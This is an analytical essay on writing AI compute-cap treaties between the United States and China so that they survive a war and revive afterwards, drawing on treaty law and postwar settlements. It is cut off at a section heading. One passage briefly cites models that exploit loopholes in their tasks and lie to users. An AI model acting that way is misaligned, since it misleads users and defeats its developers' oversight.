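# Designing AI safety agreements for wartime dormancy and postwar revival

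## What dormancy and revival mean for a treaty and its organisation

An AI safety agreement is a treaty, or a looser bargain between governments, that limits how the parties develop advanced artificial intelligence and lets them check on each other. So far, agreements with hard limits between rival powers exist only as drafts. The United States and China are the usual candidates to sign one because they lead the field, but they might also one day fight each other. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a prolonged war between them could prevent coordination on AI entirely. Drafters therefore need to work out whether an agreement can survive a war in reduced form and work again soon afterwards. Dormancy is a period in which the parties do not perform an agreement's main obligations but keep its legal existence, its records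 and some of its staff. Revival is the return of the agreement, or of the organisation that runs it, to working order after the war, by whatever legal route.

In a simple case, two powers agree to cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and each admits the other's inspectors to its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches how rivals might reach such an agreement after an AI system causes a major problem. Governments manage to shut the system down and delete every copy, and the episode convinces them that worse will follow unless they restrict the size of new training runs. Each side wants proof that the other is complying, so they add verification. A few years later, the two powers go to war over something unrelated to AI. The inspectors leave, both governments stop filing reports,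 and each begins to wonder what the other is building.

### What the agreement would regulate

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty with numerical limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and their draft is correspondingly strict. Its controls start with AI chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies make them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be kept in a declared facility, and each party must register its clusters and update the register at least every 90 days. The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the computation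 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

Under the draft, an international technical body may test new models to check whether the thresholds still make sense. The parties also promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Some developers have already published the weights of their models, the numbers that make up a trained network. The draft does not try to recall those models and only limits how much further training anyone may give them.

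The cap is meant to guard against misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend. An automated training process adjusts a modern model's hundreds of billions of weights until it performs well, and nobody can then read its goals off those weights or set them by hand. Scher and colleagues point to models that already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and they fear the same faults in a system too capable for anyone to correct. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. A misaligned system would threaten the state that built it as well as its enemy, so two belligerents could both want the cap restored, which is less obviously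 true of a limit on tanks.

### What a war can destroy

The most obvious loss is the legal obligation. Once the cap stops binding, an official who proposes a run of 10²⁵ operations no longer has to argue for breaking a treaty and only has to find the chips.

The record of who holds which chips also goes out of date, though less visibly. Under the MIRI draft, the last register before the war could be almost three months old when fighting begins. After that, the chips move, factories make more, and missiles hit some of the buildings that house them. The draft counts broken chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. This rule is sensible in peacetime, but after a war it could cause disputes over how many chips to count at each bombed data centre. Inspectors call an unbroken monitoring record "continuity of knowledge", and it lets them tell that nobody has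 moved or made anything unseen. After a break, they have to do a stocktaking, a first count and inspection that sets a new baseline.

A cluster large enough to defeat the agreement's purpose may be small enough to go undetected during a war. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, 1,600 H100s would reach the forbidden threshold of 10²⁴ in about a week, and over a two-year war they could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 such chips, but consider it unclear whether they could find one with 1,000. Even if a postwar stocktaking found the chips, it would not by itself show what they had computed.

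An agreement also depends on its inspectors, the staff who maintain its register, and the officials in each capital who know whom to call. In the MIRI draft, a Director-General heads the technical body for a four-year term, and the United States and China must agree on the appointment. If the term ended during a war between them, it is unclear who would fill the post. *The Closing Window* predicts that rebuilding the channels for mutual restraint would be extraordinarily difficult during active hostility. That prediction does not cover how quickly the channels would recover under an armistice.

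Time is the loss that no draftsman can restore. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI as a game between a leader and a follower. Computing power keeps growing while the permitted frontier stands still, so a party that cheats in secret needs less and less time to reach that frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. In the worked example, cooperation is supportable through month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends that to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring to month 31.8. These figures come from one example with a fixed lead for the leader, so the decimals deserve little weight, but the mechanism is plausible and, by inference, a war would not necessarily stop it. Chip factories would keep running unless the fighting destroyed them. (It might. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.)

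The cap itself also becomes looser as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that pace held through a three-year war, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations at the end would match one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start, so the old cap, restored unchanged, would be a much looser limit. It would be worse if one side had trained a system during the war that is dangerous merely to run. A cap on training would be too late for that system, and the parties would need controls on use, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

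### Suspended, ended or abandoned

Lawyers have separate terms for the ways a treaty can stop operating, and the term that applies determines what the two powers must do to restore the cap. The standard source is the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

Suspension temporarily releases the parties from performing a treaty towards each other, after which the same treaty applies again. The Convention allows this where the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent, among other grounds. The rest of the parties' legal relationship continues, and in the meantime they must "refrain from acts tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. While the compute cap was suspended, both powers could lawfully train above 10²⁴, but a government that burned its copy of the chip register would probably breach this duty. The Convention's general wording does not settle whether an enormous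 wartime training run would also breach it. It is also unclear whether the duty applies in wartime, because a separate article states that the Convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities.

Termination ends a treaty and releases the parties from further performance. The two powers would have to consent again to bring the cap back, which in many countries means another round of ratification, the formal approval that binds a state. Withdrawal is one party's exit from a treaty that may continue among the others, but a treaty between two parties ends when either withdraws. Exit clauses usually require notice. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft gives a period of 12 months and describes no rule for what happens to the obligations if the parties fight each other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet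 strategic nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. START allowed a party to leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it required six months' notice, and a war can begin and end in less time than that.

Resumption is the revival of a treaty that was only suspended, without new ratification. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, separates this from the revival of a terminated treaty in its *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011). After a war, states can revive a terminated treaty only by agreeing to do so, but a single state may call for a treaty to resume if a party merely suspended it because of the war. Caflisch, in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, describes this as "snapping back". The result of the call still depends on the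 nature of the treaty and of the conflict, and other grounds for ending the treaty may have arisen meanwhile. Resumption spares states a second negotiation and a second ratification, but a government that does not want inspectors can refuse to admit them, just as it could under a treaty revived by agreement.

A treaty's depositary holds the original text, receives formal notices and passes them on, and must act impartially. The parties may give the job to one or more states, or to an international organisation or its head. The Secretary-General of the United Nations is depositary for more than 550 treaties. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) lists among the sources of that authority a resolution passed in April 1946 by the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, in its last days. The role can evidently pass to a successor when the organisation holding it dissolves. A two-party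 cap might well have no depositary, and the two states would then send notices directly to each other, which is awkward between enemies. Naming a neutral depositary would take little effort.

A secretariat is the permanent staff that keeps an agreement's records, calls its meetings and runs its daily work. In the MIRI draft, the technical body fills this role, with divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research. During a war, a depositary can manage with a clerk and a place to keep documents, but a secretariat has to pay its staff and house them in offices that neither belligerent controls.

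### The dispute over dormancy

One view is that a dormant treaty is worth preserving because treaties of this kind are slow to make. The United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of intermittent negotiation to reach START. If an agreed text, an old register and a few dozen people who understand both are still available when the war ends, the parties can start from an out-of-date baseline instead of from nothing. This shortens the revival lag, the time from the end of fighting until obligations and monitoring work again.

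Critics can answer that a clause for lawful suspension makes leaving easier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, discusses the general complaint that AI agreements are unstable because each party gains by defecting and restarting the race. By its test, an agreement is better designed the less a party improves its chance of winning the race by defecting first. Applying this to suspension clauses is an inference, though a small one. Under the MIRI draft, a state that withdraws must cooperate for 12 months while the other members make sure it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A state that could suspend the cap by declaring hostilities would avoid this requirement. However, a state that went to war as a pretext would do itself serious harm, and a state fighting for survival will probably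 stop admitting enemy inspectors whatever the treaty provides. The worry is therefore strongest for small clashes, and much depends on how much fighting a war clause (a provision on what happens to the obligations if a party goes to war) requires before it releases a party from its obligations.

Others would call planning for dormancy and revival irrelevant, because the critical period will have passed by the time the war ends. This is the period in which choices about building and releasing advanced AI decide whether people can keep control of it. Its length is unknown, and war might shorten it. *The Closing Window* expects active conflict to increase the pressure on both sides to develop more advanced AI. Someone who holds this view could still favour floor obligations, the few duties that stay binding while the rest of an agreement is suspended, because they would apply during the war.

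Simple arithmetic shows where the disagreement lies, though this is again an inference and not taken from any of these works. Let *C* be the years of the critical period that remain when war breaks out, *W* the length of the war and *L* the revival lag. The revived cap then covers *C* − *W* − *L* years of the critical period, or none if that number is negative. Dormancy affects only *L*. If eight years remain and the war lasts three, a START-like nine years of renegotiation leaves no years under a working cap, while a one-year lag leaves four. If only three years remain, the same war takes up the rest of the critical period, however short the lag. The calculation leaves out the critics' point about exit, which would appear as a greater chance that a party leaves the agreement in the first place.

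### What the evidence can settle

Nobody has suspended and revived an AI treaty, so all the evidence is indirect. Treaty law can establish what the two powers would owe each other after a war and whether they would have to ratify again, but not whether they would comply. Older treaties show which arrangements drafters have thought possible, but the International Law Commission observes that drafters rarely indicate what should happen in an armed conflict, so the treaties that do are unusual.

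Histories of organisations that survived a world war explain how they did so, including who paid the staff and where the archives went. They are a poor guide to the odds of survival, because organisations that disappeared attract fewer historians. Statistical studies help with the odds, though an organisation that survives on paper may have done nothing for decades. The nearest comparison for the chip register is an inspection regime that stopped and later restarted, since it can show how long a stocktaking takes and how much stays uncertain afterwards. The comparison is loose, because a finished training run leaves a file that fits on a few disks, while uranium leaves physical traces that inspectors can sample.

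Draft AI agreements show what their drafters thought to provide for, but no war has tested any of them. There are only forecasts for the length of the critical period, *C*, which affects the arithmetic above more than any other term.

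## Treaties silent on war: the default law and revival by peace settlement

If two powers sign a compute cap that doesn't mention war and then fight each other, their lawyers have to rely on general international law, which has fewer rules on the subject than they might expect. Article 73 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* leaves open how war affects treaties. Brownlie (2005), in *First report on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, explains how this gap arose. In 1963 the International Law Commission, which prepared the Convention, concluded that it could not study the effects of war on treaties without also considering when war is lawful, which it thought inconvenient. By 1966 it gave a different reason, that war was an "entirely abnormal condition" and its consequences did not belong among the rules for normal relations.

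The Commission returned to the subject in 2004 and appointed Brownlie to lead the work. He found four theories in the literature but no generally accepted opinion, and he called the collection "relatively unsophisticated and incoherent". One theory is that war is a return to anarchy that cancels every treaty. Under another, a treaty's survival depends on whether it is compatible with the fighting, and under a third, on what its parties intended when they concluded it. A fourth, more recent theory is that states should not be able to shed their obligations by starting a war, because they no longer have a general right to go to war.

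The International Law Commission answered with 18 draft articles, adopted in 2011, which are not a treaty. As Caflisch recounts, the UN General Assembly took note of them that December and left a possible convention for later, then in 2014 postponed deciding their final form until 2017. If a government cites the articles, its enemy can reply that it never agreed to them. They carry most weight where they restate what states already did, but the Commission admits that evidence of state practice is unusually hard to identify and that it expected governments to supply little more.

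### Whether the cap survives the outbreak

Articles 3 to 7 form a sequence in which a lawyer starts with the treaty's text and looks elsewhere only if the text gives no answer.

Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, so the cap still binds both powers the day after the first missile strike. Courts have not always taken this view. In 1817 an English admiralty judge called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations vanish with the first hostilities. In 1823 the US Supreme Court took a milder view, holding that war at most suspends a treaty granting permanent rights. The Commission sided with the milder view but did not presume that treaties continue, because it feared that this would overstate the law. An official who wants to start a training run of 10²⁵ operations therefore cannot rely on the war alone and needs a further argument that the cap no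 longer applies.

A party could argue that war ends an AI safety agreement because the agreement is political. In *Karnuth v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court found that the War of 1812 had ended British subjects' right to enter the United States under a treaty of 1794. It also listed kinds of treaty that war generally annuls, including treaties of alliance and others "having a political character". The Commission accepts that war may still end political treaties. A limit on two rivals' most strategically important technology seems fairly political, although nobody has tested that classification on a similar agreement.

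Article 4 gives priority to whatever the treaty itself provides about armed conflict. Some treaties do have such clauses, but this cap has none.

Article 5 applies the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation. Some governments wanted it to refer to the parties' intention, but the Commission left that out, partly because drafters so rarely indicate what they intend for wartime. It added that parties who do have an intention would most likely express it in the treaty, "a practice worth encouraging". This is good advice, because the rules of interpretation would leave it unclear whether this cap applies during a war. If the parties wanted to prevent an AI system that might destroy them both, they need the cap as much in wartime as in peace. A 12-month notice period for withdrawal, like the one in the MIRI draft, also suggests that they wanted no quick exits. But a requirement for Chinese and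 American inspectors to approve training runs on site makes sense only between governments with working relations.

If interpretation fails, Article 6 adds outside factors, including the treaty's subject matter, purpose and number of parties, and the war's extent, intensity and duration. A long war across the western Pacific would give much stronger grounds for suspending a compute cap than a week of skirmishes around a reef. But in the first week, nobody knows how large or long the war will be. The article gives no thresholds, and both governments would be judging their own case.

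Whether a cap on AI training still binds a country at war may depend on whether neutral states have joined it. In a letter of January 1948, the legal adviser of the US State Department gave his government's view that the Second World War had stopped the execution of non-political multilateral treaties only between enemies, and that they remained in force between each belligerent and the neutral parties. A country can apply a postal convention this way, by refusing the enemy's letters and still carrying a neutral's, but if it trains a model above a cap of 10²⁴ operations, it exceeds the cap with respect to every party. If ten neutral states had also joined, a belligerent that exceeded the cap would breach its duty to all ten, even if its duty to its enemy was suspended. This is an inference, and the letter's restriction to non-political treaties weakens it. Still, it gives drafters a legal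 reason to include neutral states rather than limit the cap to two powers.

Article 7 refers to an annex of twelve kinds of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue in wartime, at least in part. The list includes treaties on the law of war, boundaries, human rights, the environment, rivers and diplomatic relations, but not arms control. It is only indicative, so the omission does not prove that arms control treaties lapse. However, a lawyer defending the cap starts without a presumption in its favour.

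The argument that the cap counts as an environmental treaty because it guards against a catastrophe for everyone would probably fail. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered whether states had meant environmental treaties to impose total restraint during a war. It did not think they could have meant to give up their right of self-defence. A government that believed it needed a larger model to defend itself would rely on the same reasoning.

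The annex does, however, include the founding treaties of international organisations. If the two powers had set up their technical body in a separate charter, that charter would be presumed to survive even while the numerical limits were in dispute. The Commission adds that an organisation's own rules still govern whether its members take part and whether its activities pause. The presumption would therefore keep the organisation in existence but would not give its inspectors access to any site. It would still be worth having, and the drafters would only need to write a second document to get it.

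### Suspending all of it, or part

A government that wants to stop performing the treaty because of the war must notify the other parties or the depositary under Article 9. The notice takes effect when the other side receives it. If nobody sends one, the treaty continues to apply. The other party may object within a reasonable time, and the two must then settle the dispute by peaceful means, such as negotiation, arbitration or a court. Two countries at war are unlikely to arbitrate over a chip register, so in practice the objection would stay unresolved until the war ended. Until then, neither side could be sure whether the cap was lawfully suspended.

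Under Article 12, a government that delays can also lose the right to suspend if it knows the facts and its conduct shows that it accepts the treaty's continued operation. One that kept filing register updates for six months of war might have waived its right. The rule is meant to preserve a minimum of good faith, but it could lead a cautious legal adviser to send a notice of suspension on the first day to avoid losing the right.

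Suspension normally covers the whole treaty. Article 11 allows part of it to stay in force only if the suspended clauses are separable in their application, they were not an essential basis of the other side's consent, and continued performance of the rest would not be unjust. The cap and its inspections would probably fail this test. Each power accepted the cap because it could check on the other, so inspection was an essential basis of its consent. Keeping the cap without inspections would also favour whichever side had better spies. The duty to preserve the chip register is a stronger candidate for survival, since each government can perform it at home.

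National courts have also reasoned clause by clause. In *Techt v. Hughes*, Judge Cardozo held that the land rights clause of an 1829 treaty survived war between the United States and Austria-Hungary. The US Supreme Court followed him in *Clark v. Allen* (1947), when it considered whether Germans could still inherit from Americans under a 1923 treaty. It asked whether the clause was incompatible with wartime national policy and found that it was not. A clause on archiving a register would easily pass that test, but one admitting enemy inspectors to a working data centre would not. These cases are weak authority for an AI agreement, however, because they concern heirs and landowners whose inheritances had no bearing on the outcome of the war.

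Even in private matters, court rulings have conflicted on whether war ends a treaty. During the Second World War, a landlord in Avignon tried to remove his Italian tenant, who relied on a Franco-Italian treaty of 1930. In 1943 France's highest civil court ruled that the outbreak of war does not by itself suspend private-law treaties. Six years later the same court's full assembly held that the 1930 treaty had lapsed when the war began. If judges can reach opposite conclusions in a dispute over a lease, the lawyers of two enemy governments could easily disagree about whether a compute cap still applies.

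Two further articles depend on who started the war. Under Article 14, a state acting in self-defence may suspend a treaty to the extent that its operation is incompatible with that defence. The state may not terminate the treaty on this ground, which makes revival easier. Article 15 bars an aggressor from suspending or ending a treaty if it would benefit from doing so. Together, these articles would let the victim train large models for its defence while the attacker remained under the cap.

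This arrangement would almost certainly break down between the United States and China. The Commission leaves the finding of aggression primarily to the UN Security Council, where both countries hold a veto. Without a finding, each state may proceed under the ordinary articles, and both would claim to be defending themselves. It is also unclear what "incompatible" covers. A model that guides air defences might need more computation than the cap allows, but so might one whose military value is purely speculative, and the articles do not distinguish between the two.

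The enemies are free to settle all this by agreement. Article 8 confirms that belligerents can still conclude treaties with each other, through a neutral state if necessary, and can agree to suspend or amend an existing one. A short exchange of notes through Switzerland could fix the date on which the cap stopped applying and the records each side would keep, though two governments at war might not make even that small effort.

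### The route back without a peace treaty

Article 13 covers the period after the fighting and distinguishes revival by agreement from resumption at one state's request. A single state may ask for a suspended treaty to resume because the war was the ground for suspension, and that ground no longer exists once the war ends.

This looks encouraging for the cap, but Article 18 preserves the other grounds for leaving a treaty, and a war would provide plenty of them. If one power discovered that the other had secretly trained a large model before the war, it could claim a material breach. Either power could claim a fundamental change of circumstances if AI had advanced so far that a limit of 10²⁴ operations no longer restrained anything dangerous. A government that did not want the cap back would therefore have several respectable ways to refuse a request to revive it.

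The articles also do not fix when treaties resume after the armed conflict is over, and the Commission leaves the timing to be decided case by case. In its 1948 letter on American practice after the Second World War, the State Department treated non-political multilateral treaties with Italy as operating again only from 15 September 1947, when the peace treaty came into force, four years after the Italian armistice. The British Foreign Office wrote in the same month as that letter that such treaties "revived automatically with the peace". It thought the same would probably apply to technical treaties whose parties were all belligerents, though no case had yet arisen. In a war between the two parties to a two-power cap, all the parties would be belligerents, but the cap is not obviously a technical treaty.

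The duty not to obstruct a suspended treaty's resumption comes from Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, and the 2011 articles contain no counterpart. Article 72 covers suspensions made under the treaty's own provisions or in accordance with the Convention. A government that suspended the cap because of its own reading of the Article 6 factors could argue that its suspension was neither, and could cite Article 73 in support. The duty would apply much more clearly if the cap had its own suspension clause, which alone is a fairly strong reason to write one. Even then, a careful drafter would repeat the duty in the treaty itself, since the United States has never ratified the Convention.

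Under the default law, the war would probably suspend the cap without ending it, but either power could contest the date of suspension, whether individual clauses survived, and the right to resume.

### How the victors brought treaties back

After both world wars, the winning governments avoided most of these uncertainties by deciding for themselves which treaties would return.

The US State Department's *Section II.—Treaties (Art. 282 à 295)*, an annotated text from the Treaty of Versailles, shows how much sorting it took to revive treaties after the war. Article 282 listed 26 groups of multilateral economic and technical treaties that would apply again with Germany, including those on submarine cables, the Suez Canal, the protection of birds useful to farmers, poisonous phosphorus in matches and the standard pitch for tuning instruments. The postal, telegraph and radio conventions applied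 again only under certain conditions. For radio, Germany had to accept in advance any new convention made within five years, even if it took no part in writing it.

Bilateral treaties were subject to a stricter rule. Article 289 of the Treaty of Versailles gave each Allied government six months from the treaty's entry into force to tell Germany which ones it wanted to revive. Germany had no right to choose any itself. A treaty revived on the date of the notice, and those that no government named ended permanently. The rule applied even to signatories that had broken off relations with Germany but never fought it.

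The Allies made little use of their right to choose which treaties to revive. Britain sent its list on 25 June 1920, about two weeks before the deadline, and struck the words "German protectorate" from a revived agreement on money orders because Germany no longer had any protectorates. The State Department records lists from only four other countries, Belgium, France, Greece and Italy, and notes that comparatively few treaties were revived, which suggests that an agreement had poor prospects if it depended on a foreign ministry remembering to name it.

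The 1947 peace treaty with Italy followed the same design. Article 44, in the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, gave each Allied power six months to notify Italy of the bilateral treaties it wished to keep or revive, and abrogated the rest. Any provision that conflicted with the peace treaty had to be removed. Article 7 of the *Treaty of Peace with Japan* (1951), in the text in The World and Japan Database, gave the Allies a year to choose. The treaties they named revived three months after notice, and the rest ended.

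The settlement with Japan also left large gaps. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The signing of the San Francisco Peace Treaty* (2023) names the Soviet Union, China and India among the countries that did not join it, so Article 7 did not cover their treaties with Japan. Germany had no general peace treaty after 1945, and so no single list of treaties to revive or deadline for reviving them. This left some questions to private litigants and courts. In 1954, a Californian appeal court was still hearing an argument about whether the war had ended the tax exemption for the German consulate in San Francisco.

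The table gives the legal lag in each case. The date of entry into force for Italy comes from the Dutch government's record of ratifications, *Treaty of Peace between the Allied and Associated Powers and Italy* (1947), and the date for Japan comes from the UK Parliament's *Treaty of Peace with Japan (With Declarations and Protocol)* (1951). Each deadline is the treaty's date of entry into force plus its notice period.

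| Settlement | Armistice or surrender | Peace treaty in force | Deadline for notices | Lag to entry into force | Lag to deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Versailles | 11 November 1918 | 10 January 1920 | 10 July 1920 | 1 year 2 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Italy | 3 September 1943 | 15 September 1947 | 15 March 1948 | 4 years | 4 years 6 months |
| Japan | 2 September 1945 | 28 April 1952 | 28 April 1953 | 6 years 8 months | 7 years 8 months |
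| Germany after 1945 | 8 May 1945 | No general peace treaty | None | Open-ended | Open-ended |

A Japanese treaty that an Allied power named on the last possible day would have revived three months later, almost eight years after the surrender. Italy's figure depends on the starting date, because the war continued after Italy's armistice. Counted from the German surrender in May 1945, the lag to entry into force is about two years and four months. It was longer for countries that ratified late. The Dutch government gives September 1948 for Belgium and January 1949 for Brazil.

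Most of the delay came before the peace treaties took effect, and the main obstacle was getting a peace treaty at all. Once Versailles was in force, Britain took five and a half months to choose which treaties to revive and send a letter, and it could have done so sooner. A compute cap that had to wait for a peace treaty could therefore stay out of force for years after the fighting ended. Full revival would take longer than the legal steps alone, because inspectors would still have to return and count the chips.

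Three settlements are a small sample. All followed wars that ended in one side's clear defeat, and the Allies had no technology race to make them hurry. Governments frightened of each other's AI projects might move faster, but they might also find it harder to agree.

### Restoring lost time

Some treaty rights depend on deadlines, which can pass during a war while the holders are unable to act. An inventor who filed for a patent in 1914 could hardly pay fees or complete formalities in an enemy country. In June 1920, Germany, France and seven other parties agreed to reopen deadlines that the war had interrupted. According to the State Department, the extensions ran for six months to a year from the agreement's entry into force, which for Germany was 30 September 1920. An inventor could therefore complete a step in 1921 that had been due in 1914.

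Japan's peace treaty went further for authors. Article 15 excluded the period from 7 December 1941 until the treaty came into force, more than a decade later, from the term of Allied copyrights in Japan. Owners received this extension without applying or paying. Where a book had to be translated by a deadline to secure the translation rights, the deadline was extended by the same period plus six months.

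An AI agreement also sets time limits, such as the MIRI draft's deadlines for register updates, its Director-General's term and its notice period for withdrawal. If one power gives the required 12 months' notice, war breaks out three months later and the fighting lasts two years, the 2011 articles do not settle whether that power has left the treaty or still has nine months to go. By analogy with copyright, a drafter could pause the notice period from the first day of the war until the cap resumed, so that neither side left the treaty while the other was unable to respond.

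Leaving the war years out of copyright terms worked because a novel from 1941 was the same novel in 1952. The same approach would work for notice periods and terms of office in an AI agreement, but not for the compute cap, because training methods would have improved during the war and the same amount of compute would produce a more capable model.

### If nobody wins

In 1919 Germany questioned why the victors should choose which treaties to revive. It wanted every multilateral treaty in force at the outbreak of war to return, with a later review to decide which needed changing. For bilateral treaties, it proposed that either side could identify provisions that no longer worked and that special commissions should settle the matter. The Allies refused, replying that they could not keep in force the treaties Germany had imposed on its allies, on defeated enemies and even on some neutrals, and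 that they therefore saw no need for negotiation. The peace treaty abolished Germany's 1918 settlements with Russia and Romania. But the Allies promised not to split bilateral treaties so that one side kept only rights and the other only duties.

The Allies' sole right to choose which treaties to revive partly reflected a sensible distrust of agreements made under threat of force. The British jurist Fitzmaurice, whom the International Law Commission quotes, praised the notice procedure because it settled the position of every bilateral treaty beyond doubt, on a subject full of confusion. But the procedure could have provided that certainty without leaving the choice to one side, and the Allies held it alone because they had won and Germany could not refuse.

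If an AI war produced a winner, the same method could restore a cap within weeks of a peace treaty, though perhaps not the original one. Versailles limited the German armed forces without matching limits on the French. A victorious power could likewise ban large training runs in the defeated country and continue its own. That would relieve its fear of the enemy's AI but not reduce the danger from a misaligned system at home, which was the reason for a mutual cap.

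If a war ended without a victor, neither power could give the other a list of treaties to revive, as victors used to do. They could agree to revive the cap, or one could call for it to resume and hope that the other accepted. They might not even have a peace treaty to trigger the older doctrine of automatic revival. The Korean War, for example, ended with an armistice in 1953, and no peace treaty has followed. If lawyers insisted on a formal peace, the cap could stay suspended indefinitely, long after the fighting had stopped.

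For two undefeated powers, the German proposal that the Allies rejected is a better model than the treaty they imposed at Versailles. It would have revived every treaty in force when war broke out and left the two sides to argue afterwards about what to change. Versailles ended any treaty that governments forgot to revive, whereas under the German scheme for multilateral treaties it would have returned unless a government, even a distracted or divided one, acted to keep it out.

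Article 12 of Japan's peace treaty contains another arrangement that equals could borrow. While Japan and the Allies negotiated new commercial treaties, Japan owed each Allied country favourable trade treatment for four years, but only as much as that country gave in return. Two exhausted powers could similarly adopt an interim cap while they negotiated new limits, with each bound only as long as the other complied. They would need some way to check compliance, and inspectors might not have returned yet.

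If the war or one of the governments has terminated the compute cap, ratification is the remaining obstacle to reviving it. The State Department notes that Article 295 of the Treaty of Versailles made ratifying the peace treaty count as ratifying the 1912 Opium Convention, which many countries had signed but neglected to ratify. The convention gained 34 ratifications this way. A peace treaty between two AI powers could bring the old compute cap back into force the same way, without a second vote in either country.

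The cap would then depend on the peace treaty, which may be rejected or delayed. The US Senate refused to approve Versailles, and the United States made its own peace with Germany only on 25 August 1921, almost three years after the armistice. In that agreement, the US Senate's *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1921), the United States claimed the benefit of the Versailles clauses on older treaties. It would be safer to put the revival clause in the armistice itself, so that the cap could resume the day fighting stopped. The law permits this, since an armistice is already an agreement between enemies. A legislature might later object that a handful of negotiators had restored a treaty without asking it, but inspectors could have started counting by then.

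## Treaties with war clauses: what the texts say and how states used them

The two powers could settle many of these disputes in peacetime by adding a war clause to their compute cap. The naval agreements of the 1920s and 1930s had such clauses and are a reasonable comparison for AI. Battleships were expensive, took years to build and drove a race between rivals who each feared falling behind. But spies could count battleships in harbour, so the naval limits were easier to verify than a cap on training compute would be.

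### The Washington clause of 1922

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. To reach these totals, the three largest navies had to destroy ships they owned or had begun to build. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, by New Zealand's delegate (Salmond, 1922), lists 30 American ships, 20 British and 18 Japanese. Fifteen of the American ships were unfinished, and the United States had already spent $332 million on them.

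Article XXII, as printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), let a party suspend most of its obligations if it became engaged in a war that "in its opinion" affected its naval defence. The party first had to notify the others and state that the emergency required suspension. It did not have to prove this, and the clause gave the others no right to object.

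The other parties then had to consult about temporary changes among themselves. Any agreement had to satisfy each country's constitutional procedures, which for the United States could have meant a vote in the Senate. If the talks failed, each of them could suspend its own obligations too, even if it was at peace. This leniency was reasonable because the limits only made sense in relation to each other. If Britain had gone to war and built ten battleships, Japan's 315,000 tons would have given it much less security, whether or not Japan took part in the fighting.

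Suspension lasted "for the period of hostilities", after which all the parties would hold a conference to consider modifying the treaty. On a literal reading, the old limits applied again as soon as hostilities ended, even if there was no peace treaty yet and the conference agreed on nothing. A government that wanted looser limits would therefore have had to persuade the others.

The treaty set no host or deadline for the postwar conference, although another article gave the parties one year to meet after a notice of termination. It also had no rule for ships built during the suspension. If a belligerent had finished its war 200,000 tons over its limit, the conference would presumably have had to decide which ships to scrap and who should pay for them. A compute cap would face the same problem with any large model that a party trained during the war.

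### The two duties that stayed binding

Articles XIII and XVII continued to bind every party throughout a suspension, which makes them an early example of floor obligations.

Article XIII prohibited turning a ship that the treaty had marked for scrapping back into a warship. The one exception allowed each party to convert two such hulls into aircraft carriers. Without this article, a government might have delayed scrapping its ships in the hope that a war would release them from the treaty.

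Article XIII placed very little burden on a belligerent, because the treaty required most of the ships it covered to be scrapped early. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, each navy had to strip its condemned ships of guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments, radios, and either armour or engines. It had to finish scrapping them within eighteen months. The treaty took effect in August 1923, so most of these ships no longer existed by early 1925. The article still mattered for the few ships that navies could keep as gunnery targets or training ships, and for older ships that later became due for replacement.

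Article XVII barred a party at war from using in its own navy any undelivered warship that its yards were building or had built for a foreign customer. In August 1914, Britain had taken over two battleships that its yards had built for the Ottoman Empire. Because the article applied only in wartime, a right to suspend it in wartime would have left it with no effect.

Both articles prohibited an action and required no cooperation between enemies, such as inspections or reports. A violation would have been hard to hide once the ship put to sea. Neither article deprived a navy of anything it had counted on using. By inference, the nearest equivalents in an AI agreement would be a ban on rebuilding decommissioned computing clusters and a ban on seizing chips that belong to a neutral customer. A ban on restoring a deleted model would be a weaker equivalent because a model, unlike a battleship,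 can be copied, and somebody may have kept a copy.

The Second World War did not test the Washington Naval Treaty's provision for a postwar conference, because the treaty had ended on 31 December 1936. Any party could end it for everyone with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. Japan occupied Manchuria and Italy invaded Ethiopia while the treaty was in force, but neither appears to have invoked its war clause, Article XXII.

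### The London clause and September 1939

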